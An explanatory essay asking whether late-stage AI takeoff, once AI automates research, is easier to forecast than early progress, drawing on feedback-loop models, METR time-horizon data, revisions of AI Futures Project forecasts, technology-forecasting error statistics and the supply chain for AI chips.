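# Whether physical bottlenecks make late-stage AI takeoff more predictable than early-stage progress

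## The claim, and what "more predictable" would mean

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from helping with AI research to far exceeding human ability and transforming industry. People who study it disagree about whether it will happen, whether it would last months or many years, and how well anyone could forecast it.

Some argue that the later part of AI takeoff should be easier to forecast than the earlier part. On this view, progress has so far depended on researchers' ideas, and nobody can predict when those will come. Once AI does the research itself, ideas become plentiful, and the pace of change depends on electric power, chip factories and construction capacity, which take years to expand and which analysts can measure. The opposing view is that forecasting fails at that stage, because AI could improve its own software on existing chips at a speed nobody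 knows how to estimate.

### Where the late stage begins

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the classic measure of takeoff speed: the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as a person across the board, to superintelligence. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, calls both terms slippery and suggests watching physical technology instead. The question is then how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and computer hardware would make in each calendar year if, in 2028, AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. On a fast view, AI improves itself far beyond human level within months, while physical technology hardly changes, and then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months or even days. On a slow view, AI must also automate physical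 work before the feedback loop can start, and the world becomes unrecognisable over some years. Sceptics expect research to speed up modestly, or only to maintain a pace that would otherwise have slowed.

An older measure of takeoff, from *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of economic tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The paper's forecast gave about a 15% chance that this would take less than one year and about a 60% chance that it would take less than five. The ratio of the 90th percentile to the 10th is a convenient measure of a forecast's spread. Here the 10th percentile is below one year and the 90th is above five, so the spread is more than five.

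In the early stage of takeoff, which includes the present, people still do or direct an essential part of AI research. The late stage starts once AI can do all the research that improves AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses a milestone that can serve as the border, the Superhuman AI Researcher. It is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. This border is a little imprecise, since a company could pass that test and still get something useful from its human researchers.

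The milestone may also be close. Lifland and colleagues all expect it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's figures, the company's AI model Claude "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

The claim about predictability concerns what happens after the border, so a forecast could be very accurate about how long the late stage takes and still be useless for predicting when it happens. Anyone who wants to know what the world will look like in 2032 also needs the date of the border, which is uncertain. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers both the dates of milestones and the speed of takeoff. The evaluation organisation METR objects that changing one uncertain parameter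 in it, which controls how quickly AI becomes able to handle longer tasks, could move the full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts only the time until full coding automation or a superhuman researcher. Its model does not separate research taste, the ability to pick promising experiments, from software engineering, so it does not cover the time from a superhuman researcher to superintelligence.

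### Three feedback loops

AI can speed up its own progress by three routes, each with its own delay. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) calls them feedback loops, because better AI helps to make still better AI.

In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and training of its successors on existing chips. The main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a leading model. Improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning, take much less time.

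In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and better ways of making them. Companies such as the chip designer NVIDIA, the manufacturer TSMC and the equipment maker ASML do this work now. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but the new chips make little difference until there are many of them compared with the old ones. Based on the growth of NVIDIA's revenue, Davidson and colleagues estimate that the industry needs about 12 months to print as many AI chips as it has already made.

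In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, power plants and data centres. This loop has the longest delay, because a new chip factory takes years to build.

Delay matters because gains compound once per loop. If each loop doubled AI's research ability, then after a year a three-month loop would have multiplied it by 16, a twelve-month loop would have doubled it, and a three-year loop would not yet have increased it. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies this delay, the generation time, as a neglected parameter.

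Davidson and colleagues expect automation to reach software first. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can generate the training data for it themselves. Chip research comes later because much of it depends on knowledge that specialists pass from master to apprentice, and because its experiments are physical. Chip production probably comes last because it needs advanced robots.

They then sketch three scenarios that they find fairly plausible, and the claim fares differently in each:

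- **Gradual.** Software and chip design are too weak to accelerate progress on their own. Growth starts at about the pace of 2020–2024, held back by the time it takes to build things, and eventually becomes extremely fast. Physical lead times set the pace from the beginning.
- **Bumpy.** Software efficiency shoots up about a thousandfold and then slows. Factories catch up later. Physical lead times matter, but only after a burst they did little to restrain.
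- **Rapid.** Software improves a millionfold or more over months, and the resulting technology cuts the delays for chips and factories before any slowdown sets in. Lead times measured today would tell a forecaster very little.

### From abundant labour to a forecast

Written out, the argument for predictability has four steps.

1. Automated researchers can run in many copies, so research labour becomes abundant.
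2. Physical inputs such as chips, power and factories then become the binding inputs, meaning the ones whose shortage sets the pace.
3. Physical inputs have long lead times, which analysts can measure.
4. Therefore analysts can forecast the pace.

*Limiting factors to predict AI take off speed*, a forum post, illustrates the idea of a binding input with bacteria in a test tube. If the bacteria grow only as fast as they can take up glucose, adding glucose speeds up their growth until some other reaction in the cell becomes the slowest. After that, more glucose has no effect. Anyone predicting the new growth rate has to know which reaction that will be. Similarly, knowing that "something physical" will limit automated research is not enough to predict its speed. A forecaster needs to know whether chips, electricity or something else will be in short supply, and when one shortage will give way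 to another.

Long lead times make forecasting easier. If a chip factory takes three years to build, any factory that opens in 2029 is already under construction in 2026, so a forecaster can learn something about 2029 by counting building sites in 2026. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives as its best guess that every tenfold increase in the scale of computing power adds around a year between starting a project and deploying the product. It also estimates that OpenAI's computing power had been growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate a tenfold increase takes about 2.9 years, so an extra year of waiting would slow growth substantially.

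Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) comes close to this conclusion. It argues that forecasters have thought hard about how good AI will get but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It proposes picking a technology, fixing some assumptions about the AI (for instance, that it can replace any remote worker and runs on a single high-end chip), and working out the time or resources needed. Epoch AI could think of only one public example, by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in a matter of weeks.

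That is somewhat encouraging for the claim. Epoch AI says this sort of work is better at showing what is possible than at predicting when it will happen. In one of its examples, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky correctly calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, but his calculation didn't show when they would. The first rocket reached outer space 41 years later. Epoch AI also acknowledges that it selected successes for the essay.

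Binder's solar system points to another difficulty. Lead times measured in 2026 reflect how long human crews take to build factories and power plants with today's machines. If robots could double an energy system in weeks, those measurements would no longer apply in the late stage, when they become important. Davidson and colleagues expect delays to shorten as AI advances, but they do not say by how much, and it is hard to see how they could estimate it.

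### The case that the late stage is harder

The rival view is that abundant labour may not make physical inputs the bottleneck, because automated researchers could get so much more out of each chip that the number of chips hardly matters for a while.

In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about the software-only singularity. In this scenario, AI finds ways to use a fixed pool of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data far more efficiently, and the improved AI finds more. Erdil says this could fit something like ten years of progress into six months. He puts the chance of it happening in the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They therefore disagree widely about whether physical inputs will determine the pace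 of progress at all.

The disagreement centres on how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. A companion note by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, calls this number r. If r is above one, each improvement arrives faster than the last, while if it is below one, progress slows after the initial boost from automation. The note cites a central estimate of 1.2 with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both outcomes.

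Davidson and colleagues say that the strengths of the three loops probably rise and fall together, because each depends on how much extra intelligence helps research. Errors in estimating those strengths would therefore tend to add up instead of partly cancelling, which they say makes extreme outcomes more likely.

The evidence is also uneven, because a data centre is hard to hide but an algorithm that doubles the output of every chip inside it leaves no outward sign. *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (Forethought, 2026), by James Tillman and Tom Davidson, discusses why the data that would settle the question is held by AI companies, and argues for publishing it. Until it is published, outsiders may have good figures for the physical inputs but poor ones for the software that multiplies their effect.

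The rival view still includes one physical constraint. Bostrom once defined a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes, hours or days. Davidson and colleagues consider such a takeoff very unlikely, because computing power is limited and training a new model takes months.

### Four things to forecast

"The pace of takeoff" could mean at least four quantities, and the claim may be true of one and false of another.

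The simplest measure is the computing power in use, which depends on how many chips are running and how fast they calculate. Effective compute multiplies that by the efficiency of the software. A third measure is the date AI reaches a given capability, such as being able to do any job a remote worker can do. The fourth is physical output, such as robots, steel and electric power.

Software efficiency has recently tripled each year, by the estimate Davidson and colleagues use. If it triples again in a year when computing power grows two- to threefold, effective compute grows six- to ninefold. If the bumpy scenario's thousandfold software gain happens in that year instead, effective compute grows 2,000- to 3,000-fold on the same chips. A forecaster who could not tell which case would occur would know the growth in computing power to within a factor of 1.5, but the growth in effective compute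 only to within a factor of 500.

Physical output can diverge from capability even more sharply. On the fast view Cotra describes, physical technology barely improves during the software explosion. Someone could forecast steel production for those months almost perfectly and still misjudge what AI can do by more than any existing scale can measure.

Physical units such as tonnes and megawatts are also safer measures of output than gross domestic product (GDP). Epoch AI warns that GDP can be a poor guide to the technologies people care about, and that measured growth could even fall during full automation.

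### A ceiling is a different kind of forecast

Some of the strongest statements about the late stage are upper bounds. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses US government tables of what 398 industries buy from one another to calculate the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output in its own expansion. The paper later calculates each sector's payback time, which is how long the sector's equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, counting everything its suppliers use up. Each payback time limits how fast the whole economy can grow.

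A firm upper limit on growth can still leave a wide range of possible outcomes. If output can at most double each year, it will be no more than 32 times larger after five years, but it might be only 1.1 times larger if nobody builds the factories. Forecasting a single figure within that range requires knowing what investors, governments and voters will do, as well as what machines can do. The limit also depends on the technology, and rises if machines that pay for themselves sooner replace the current ones.

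### Errors in size and errors in time

Suppose an analyst is confident that computing power will grow between two- and threefold every year but cannot narrow that range. The forecast becomes less precise the further ahead it looks, because the uncertainty compounds each year.

| Years ahead | Twofold a year | Threefold a year | Ratio of high to low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 3.4 |
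| 5 | 32 | 243 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 58 |

If the two rates are the 10th and 90th percentiles of the forecast, the five-year spread is about 7.6. The same uncertainty looks much smaller when measured in years. A hundredfold increase takes 6.6 years at the lower rate and 4.2 at the higher, a gap of about two and a half years.

How mild a 7.6-fold error in effective compute looks depends on the speed of growth. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, which Davidson and colleagues estimate is its recent pace, the error makes a forecast early or late by about ten and a half months. They also consider a theoretical maximum at which effective compute doubles roughly every day, where the same error is about three days. But at that rate, a timing error of three months is 90 doublings, or a factor of about a billion billion billion. Once a very fast takeoff had begun, it would be easy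 to predict when it would reach a given level of effective compute, but nearly impossible to predict the level on a given date. The late stage could therefore be "more predictable" in years simply because everything happens quickly.

### How forecasts of technology go wrong

To judge whether a spread of 7.6 over five years is good or bad, it helps to know how well people can forecast ordinary technologies. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured this using cost records for 66 technologies. They kept the 53 with a statistically significant improvement, including transistors, solar modules, polyester fibre and Japanese beer. For each one, they made forecasts from successive past years by extending the recent trend, then compared those forecasts with actual costs.

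They worked with the logarithm of cost, so a forecast of half the true cost is as wrong as a forecast of double. In their basic model, this year's log cost equals last year's plus a steady trend plus a random shock. Each shock is permanent, so one that raises cost this year also raises the starting point for every later year.

The forecaster estimates the trend from the last m years and projects it τ years ahead. The expected squared error, measured in units of the variance of the yearly shocks, is then

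(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from accumulated shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from extrapolating a wrongly estimated trend over a longer horizon. With five years of history, the formula gives 2.4 at one year ahead, 20 at five years and 200 at twenty. The square roots of these figures show that a typical error grows from 1.5 times the size of a yearly shock to 4.5 times and then 14 times. Beyond a horizon of m years, the wrong trend adds more error than the shocks. The table above shows only the trend error, since it assumes that growth stays at the wrong rate for the whole period.

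Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 such forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon roughly in line with the formula, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. The fit was good after they corrected for the fact that shocks in neighbouring years tend to resemble each other. Longer histories improved the forecasts, at least up to the 16 years for which they show results.

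They also found, unexpectedly, that technologies that improve faster are noisier. The log cost of transistors fell by about 0.50 a year, with yearly shocks of 0.24. For solar modules the figures are 0.10 and 0.15, and for American milk 0.02 and 0.02. If the pattern extends to AI, faster growth in the late stage should bring larger forecast errors measured as ratios, though not necessarily larger errors measured in years.

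Using the figures for solar modules and their full price history, the corrected formula gives a five-year spread of about 3.4. For transistors, it gives about 6.8. So an analyst who can narrow the growth of computing power to between two- and threefold a year is forecasting about as well as trend-following would for the cost of transistors. That is respectable accuracy and a fair standard for late-stage forecasts.

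A second forecasting method provides only a limited check on the first. Wright's law relates cost to the total number of units produced, while the usual generalisation of Moore's law relates it to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two and found that in the vast majority of cases their forecasts erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. Even if both methods predict the same price for a chip in 2031, that price may be wrong.

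All of this assumes that the future comes from the same process as the past. Farmer and Lafond point out that their records contain several clear breaks in trend, and that the measured errors include the effects of those breaks. But the switch from human to automated research would be a larger break than any in their records of chemicals and household appliances, and late-stage forecasts have to extend beyond that switch.

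Things that are large, physical and slow to build, such as nuclear power stations, can still be hard to forecast. Farmer and Lafond note that expert forecasts of nuclear power stations' cost in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

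## How well early-stage progress has been forecast

Forecasters have tried to predict how much money and computing power companies would put into AI, how well AI systems would do on tests, and when those systems would reach milestones such as automating all coding. They have predicted spending and computing power most accurately and milestones least accurately. This record is a baseline for judging whether late-stage progress is easier to forecast.

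### Spending and computing power

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. It predicted that by 2023 AI would earn enough to pay for training runs costing over $100 million, and that the largest training run of 2024 would take around 5×10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Nardo counts both predictions as correct in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026). Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), forecast AI companies' revenue. Actual revenue was about 80% of the forecast in early 2026 and has since exceeded it.

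Other input forecasts have done less well. Tom Davidson's compute-centric takeoff model originally predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected, and with updated figures the model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project lowered its own projections of computing power and staff at the leading company. By August 2026 Brendan Halstead, one of the project's forecasters, had raised his expectations for investment since December.

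These examples are too few to give an error rate, and Nardo's are successes from a single scenario. They suggest that good forecasters can get inputs roughly right two or three years ahead. But accurate input forecasts did little to determine the dates. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the team could adjust its computing figures a bit without changing much else in the story.

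### METR's time horizon

To measure what AI can do, METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve relating each system's chance of success to the time people take. The system's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which that chance is one half. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, programmers take about eight hours to complete one of METR's tasks, speeding up trading software with custom code for graphics chips. A system with an eight-hour horizon would complete about half of tasks of that length, though it might need only minutes for each.

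METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Horizons at 80% reliability were about five times shorter but followed a similar trend.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. At the old pace, it would have doubled 2.9 times over the next 20 months, reaching about 7 hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The extrapolation was therefore too low by a factor of about 3.7. The old trend would not have reached 27 hours until December 2027, about 13 months later.

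However, the two figures come from different tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so they could not distinguish a 20-hour system from a 100-hour one. METR introduced a new version with longer tasks in January 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks in November.

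The January change of tasks alone made recent progress look faster, so it may account for some of the 3.7-fold miss. METR (2026) found that the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but it had not re-measured the models from before 2023. A doubling time of 3.6 months throughout would have turned one hour into 47 hours, not 27, so the fast trend does not describe the whole period either.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much uncertainty about the human times matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. If an error of that size affected the new tasks but not the old ones, the forecast's true miss could be anywhere from 1.6-fold to 8.6-fold.

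Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could have made earlier progress look faster than it was, but it does not explain the growth since March 2025, when the horizon was already about an hour.

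The kind of task matters even more than its length. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check at around 20 times METR's figure. Its author had expected a gap of only about fourfold. In the other direction, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on work inside AI companies to show that METR-based estimates at 80% reliability are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Redwood Research thinks the gap for company work is only two- or threefold. A time-horizon forecast that is accurate for METR's tasks can therefore be badly wrong about what AI can do at work.

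METR's November tests of judgment suggest the same thing. METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

### People who used the trend

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast made in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra's median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. If this uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the spread is about 4.5. Forecasting transistor costs by following the trend gives a spread of 6.8, but over five years instead of one.

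By March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. A new model had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original median, so the January forecast has held up better than Cotra's March assessment of it. The same change of tasks makes this comparison less certain.

Other forecasts were less accurate, and they erred in both directions. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, forecasters as a group overestimated progress on that year's benchmarks. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the 18 months to October 2026 and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records on geopolitical questions, did worst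 along with the general public, while AI experts did somewhat better. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. Since the errors changed direction within two years, forecasters can't simply correct for a known bias.

### When AI will automate coding

The AI Futures Project has publicly revised its forecasts several times, usually giving reasons. Its main milestone before the late stage is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its earlier forecasts used a slightly more demanding milestone, the superhuman coder.

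The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the authors' single most likely year for AGI. Their medians were somewhat later, because AGI could arrive decades after 2027 but not much before it. In April 2025, two versions of the AI Futures Project's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Lifland's own median was 2030, because the model might be flawed or incomplete.

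A new model in December 2025 moved the date to the early 2030s. With Lifland's middle parameter values, the superhuman coder arrived in December 2031, five years later than in one version of the old model. The AI Futures Project broke the change down as follows:

- **About two years** came from a smaller boost from partial automation. The old model had neglected diminishing returns to software research, and it also had a bug in how it estimated the boost.
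- **About one year** came from including experiment compute, the computing power that a laboratory spends on testing research ideas.
- **About one year** came from slower projected growth in computing power and staff.
- **About one year** came from revised parameters, mostly those for time horizons.

Only about 0.6 years of the five came from AI progress falling short of earlier expectations. Nearly all the rest came from the forecasters changing how they modeled AI progress.

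The next revision relied more on data. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. New models had kept to the fast trend, and the forecasters cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also made a judgment about what the measurements meant. After seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do, he lowered the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

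In August 2026 the forecasters gave most weight to a different measure, but the forecast dates hardly changed. The measure was coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. Kokotajlo put it at 2 and estimated that the part above 1 was doubling every five months. If an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, the part above 1 must grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date in the first half of 2028.

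Lifland and colleagues' forecasts moved sharply in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues attributed a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of theirs. METR's report was their main reason for expecting the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can also do all the coding, in 2027. If they are right, the cruder models of April 2025 were more accurate than the improved one that replaced them.

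### How wide the ranges are

Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the Automated Coder had a 10th percentile of 2027.5, a median of 2032.5 and a 90th percentile of 2085. Counting from the end of 2025, the 90th-percentile wait was 59 years, about 39 times the 10th-percentile wait of 1.5 years. Halstead's August 2026 forecast was also wide, with a 60% chance by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The probabilities from Halstead's model were higher for those dates, at 70% and nearly 90%, and seemed overconfident.

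More data will not necessarily narrow such a range. The AI Futures Project said that uncertainty should fall on average over a year, but might rise if AI appeared to be further away. The remaining probability would then be spread over more years, and computing power and staff would probably grow more slowly in those years.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, measured the pace of actual progress against the AI 2027 scenario. A score of 100% means a quantity is on schedule, and 50% means it is moving half as fast as predicted. In February 2026 their overall figure was about 65%. At that rate, the scenario's 2027 takeoff would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. With more data, they raised the figure to about 75% in July, and in August they gave a range of roughly 70 to 90%.

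The result depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combine the predictions. In February, averaging over categories gave 58 to 66% of the predicted pace, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They consider the second method worse. Any average also hides large differences between predictions. AI's acceleration of research, perhaps the most important quantity for takeoff, was at only 17% of the predicted pace. By November, Lifland and colleagues considered it five months ahead of the scenario, based on METR's estimate.

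Progress at 70 to 90% of the predicted pace is impressive for such a detailed scenario. But one quantity went from far behind schedule to well ahead of it within nine months, partly because people changed how they estimated it.

### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters. METR built one with eight to see whether the conclusions depended on the complexity. Its central equation gives the growth of software efficiency S:

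dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

Here L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so if AI does half of all tasks, each of the others gets twice as much human effort. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and computing power help, and β determines how quickly further improvements become harder to find. In a second equation, f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute, C × S, grows, and the parameter v controls how steep the curve is.

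The median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is 2032. Most of the spread in dates comes from β and v. METR lets β range from 0.3 to 1. With labour and computing power held fixed, a tenfold rise in software efficiency halves efficiency's growth rate if β is 0.3 and cuts it to a tenth if β is 1.

The range for v matters even more. Going from 50% to 99% automation requires about a thousand times more effective compute at one end of the range and about 240 million times more at the other. METR assumes that effective compute is growing about 13-fold a year, 2.6-fold from computing power and fivefold from software. If that pace stayed constant, going from 50% to 99% would take 2.7 years in the first case and 7.5 in the second.

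In METR's model, the date hardly depends on how researchers divide the credit between labour and computing power, because both grow quickly. METR finds that the date falls after 2036 only if automation is slow and returns diminish steeply. This looks much more certain than Lifland's range, but METR's parameters are educated guesses, each with a hard upper and lower limit. METR also can't easily test the model on the past, because AI did little of the research before 2025.

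### Uncertainty about past software progress

Forecasters disagree even about how fast software has already improved. In 2025, Davidson and colleagues used an estimate that efficiency triples each year. METR used a fivefold yearly gain in 2026 and called its estimates "still highly uncertain". Over five years, the first rate gives a 243-fold gain and the second a 3,125-fold gain, which is about 13 times as large.

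Researchers can't measure software efficiency directly, so they estimate how much computing power an older method would need to match a newer system. The estimate depends on the test they use to decide that two systems match. Companies now also divide computing power between several kinds of training, which makes a single figure for "training compute" less meaningful.

Access to a company's records helps in estimating its pace of progress, but the estimates remain uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Any late-stage forecast that depends on software progress therefore starts from an uncertain estimate of the current pace.

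### Whether steady trends make the early stage easier

Early-stage trends have been remarkably steady, which is a good objection to the idea that the late stage will be easier to forecast. Time horizons grew 5,400-fold between GPT-2, which managed two-second tasks, and GPT-5, which managed three-hour ones, and a straight line on a logarithmic chart described most of that growth. Someone who extended the line in March 2025 would have dated the time horizons reached by November 2026 about a year too late. There is no comparable record for the late stage, because it has not happened.

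The usual reply is that the trends were steady because spending, computing power and research staff all grew at fairly constant rates. If so, a trend should change when an important input starts growing faster or slower. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, reports that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. The post attributes this acceleration to a rapid increase in the computing power that companies used for reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding successful attempts. It predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer raise reinforcement learning's share of computing power so quickly.

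The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, still tenfold growth a year. Either another input has taken over from reinforcement learning, or AI is now doing enough of the research to keep up the pace.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. That would mean progress already depends less on the steady inputs behind past trends and more on one that grows with AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers growth in experiment compute a likely cause of the acceleration. In that case, a physical input would still explain much of the change, and forecasts of computing power would be a good starting point for forecasting capabilities.

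The reply therefore has some support, but only from a single change in the trend, which people explained after it happened. The reply also limits what the early record can show about the late stage. Six years of nearly straight trend lines are evidence that capabilities follow their inputs while people do the research, but much weaker evidence about what happens when AI does it.

Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario did well on technology but mostly badly on politics, geopolitics and culture, which Nardo expects to matter more from now on. Physical inputs such as chip factories and power plants depend on export rules, permits and elections as well as engineering, so forecasts of them may be less accurate than input forecasts have been so far.

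## Forecasting the supply of AI chips

The world's stock of AI computing power grew about 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If it keeps growing at that rate, about 85% of the stock in two years will come from chips that nobody has made yet. Nearly all of those chips will pass through a few suppliers, which tell investors each quarter how much they plan to build.

### The production chain

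The supply chain starts with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon wafers and are made only by ASML. In July, ASML (2026) said it had capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines that year. It planned to raise capacity by 30% for 2027, to about 85 machines, and was considering another 30% increase for 2028, to about 110. Epoch AI estimates that customers wait 12 to 18 months for delivery.

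Nordqvist (2026) reports in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* that by October ASML expected its capacity to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, even with that plan, and was looking into a further expansion.

TSMC uses these machines to make most of the world's leading-edge wafers. In its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company raised its capital budget for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. It is adding three factories for 3-nanometre chips, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, and converting older 5-nanometre equipment to make them too. AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*, a summary of the October call, lists nearly 20 factories in progress and says that annual capacity for the newer 2-nanometre chips should more than double in 2027. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told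 analysts that there are "no shortcuts" to a new generation of chips, which takes five to seven years from the start of development to high-volume production.

The next step, advanced packaging, joins the processor to its memory. TSMC's method, called CoWoS, places the two side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI explains that ordinary packaging cannot fit in enough connections. Wei said in July that packaging supply was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth, and he welcomed a rival's technology. TSMC allots 10–20% of its capital budget, or about $6–13 billion, to packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined.

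The memory in an AI chip is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, and it has become the chip's most expensive part. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while processor dies stayed at around 13–14%. ASML's chief executive said its customers had sold all the memory they could make in 2026, according to Newsquawk's *ASML (ASML NA) CEO says AI investments translate into a "lot of*. These customers are expanding fast, and StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) reports that ASML's business with memory makers is growing by 75%. But it takes about two years to order new machines, install them and reach high yields, so many of those ordered in 2026 will add little memory before 2028.

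Finished accelerators, the chips that train and run AI, come at the end of the supply chain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures them in H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the number for NVIDIA's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips shipped rose 65% in a single quarter, and their total computing power doubled because the newer chips are also more powerful.

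Even these figures for the present are estimates, and most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges span about a factor of two. The figures also count chips when suppliers deliver them, but some chips then wait for a data centre with enough power.

### The bottleneck keeps moving

Packaging was the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies, so wafers were plentiful for anyone who could get them packaged. By January 2026 TSMC's management considered its own wafers the main bottleneck for AI, ahead of electric power, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In July Wei complained about packaging again, and in October ASML warned about lithography machines.

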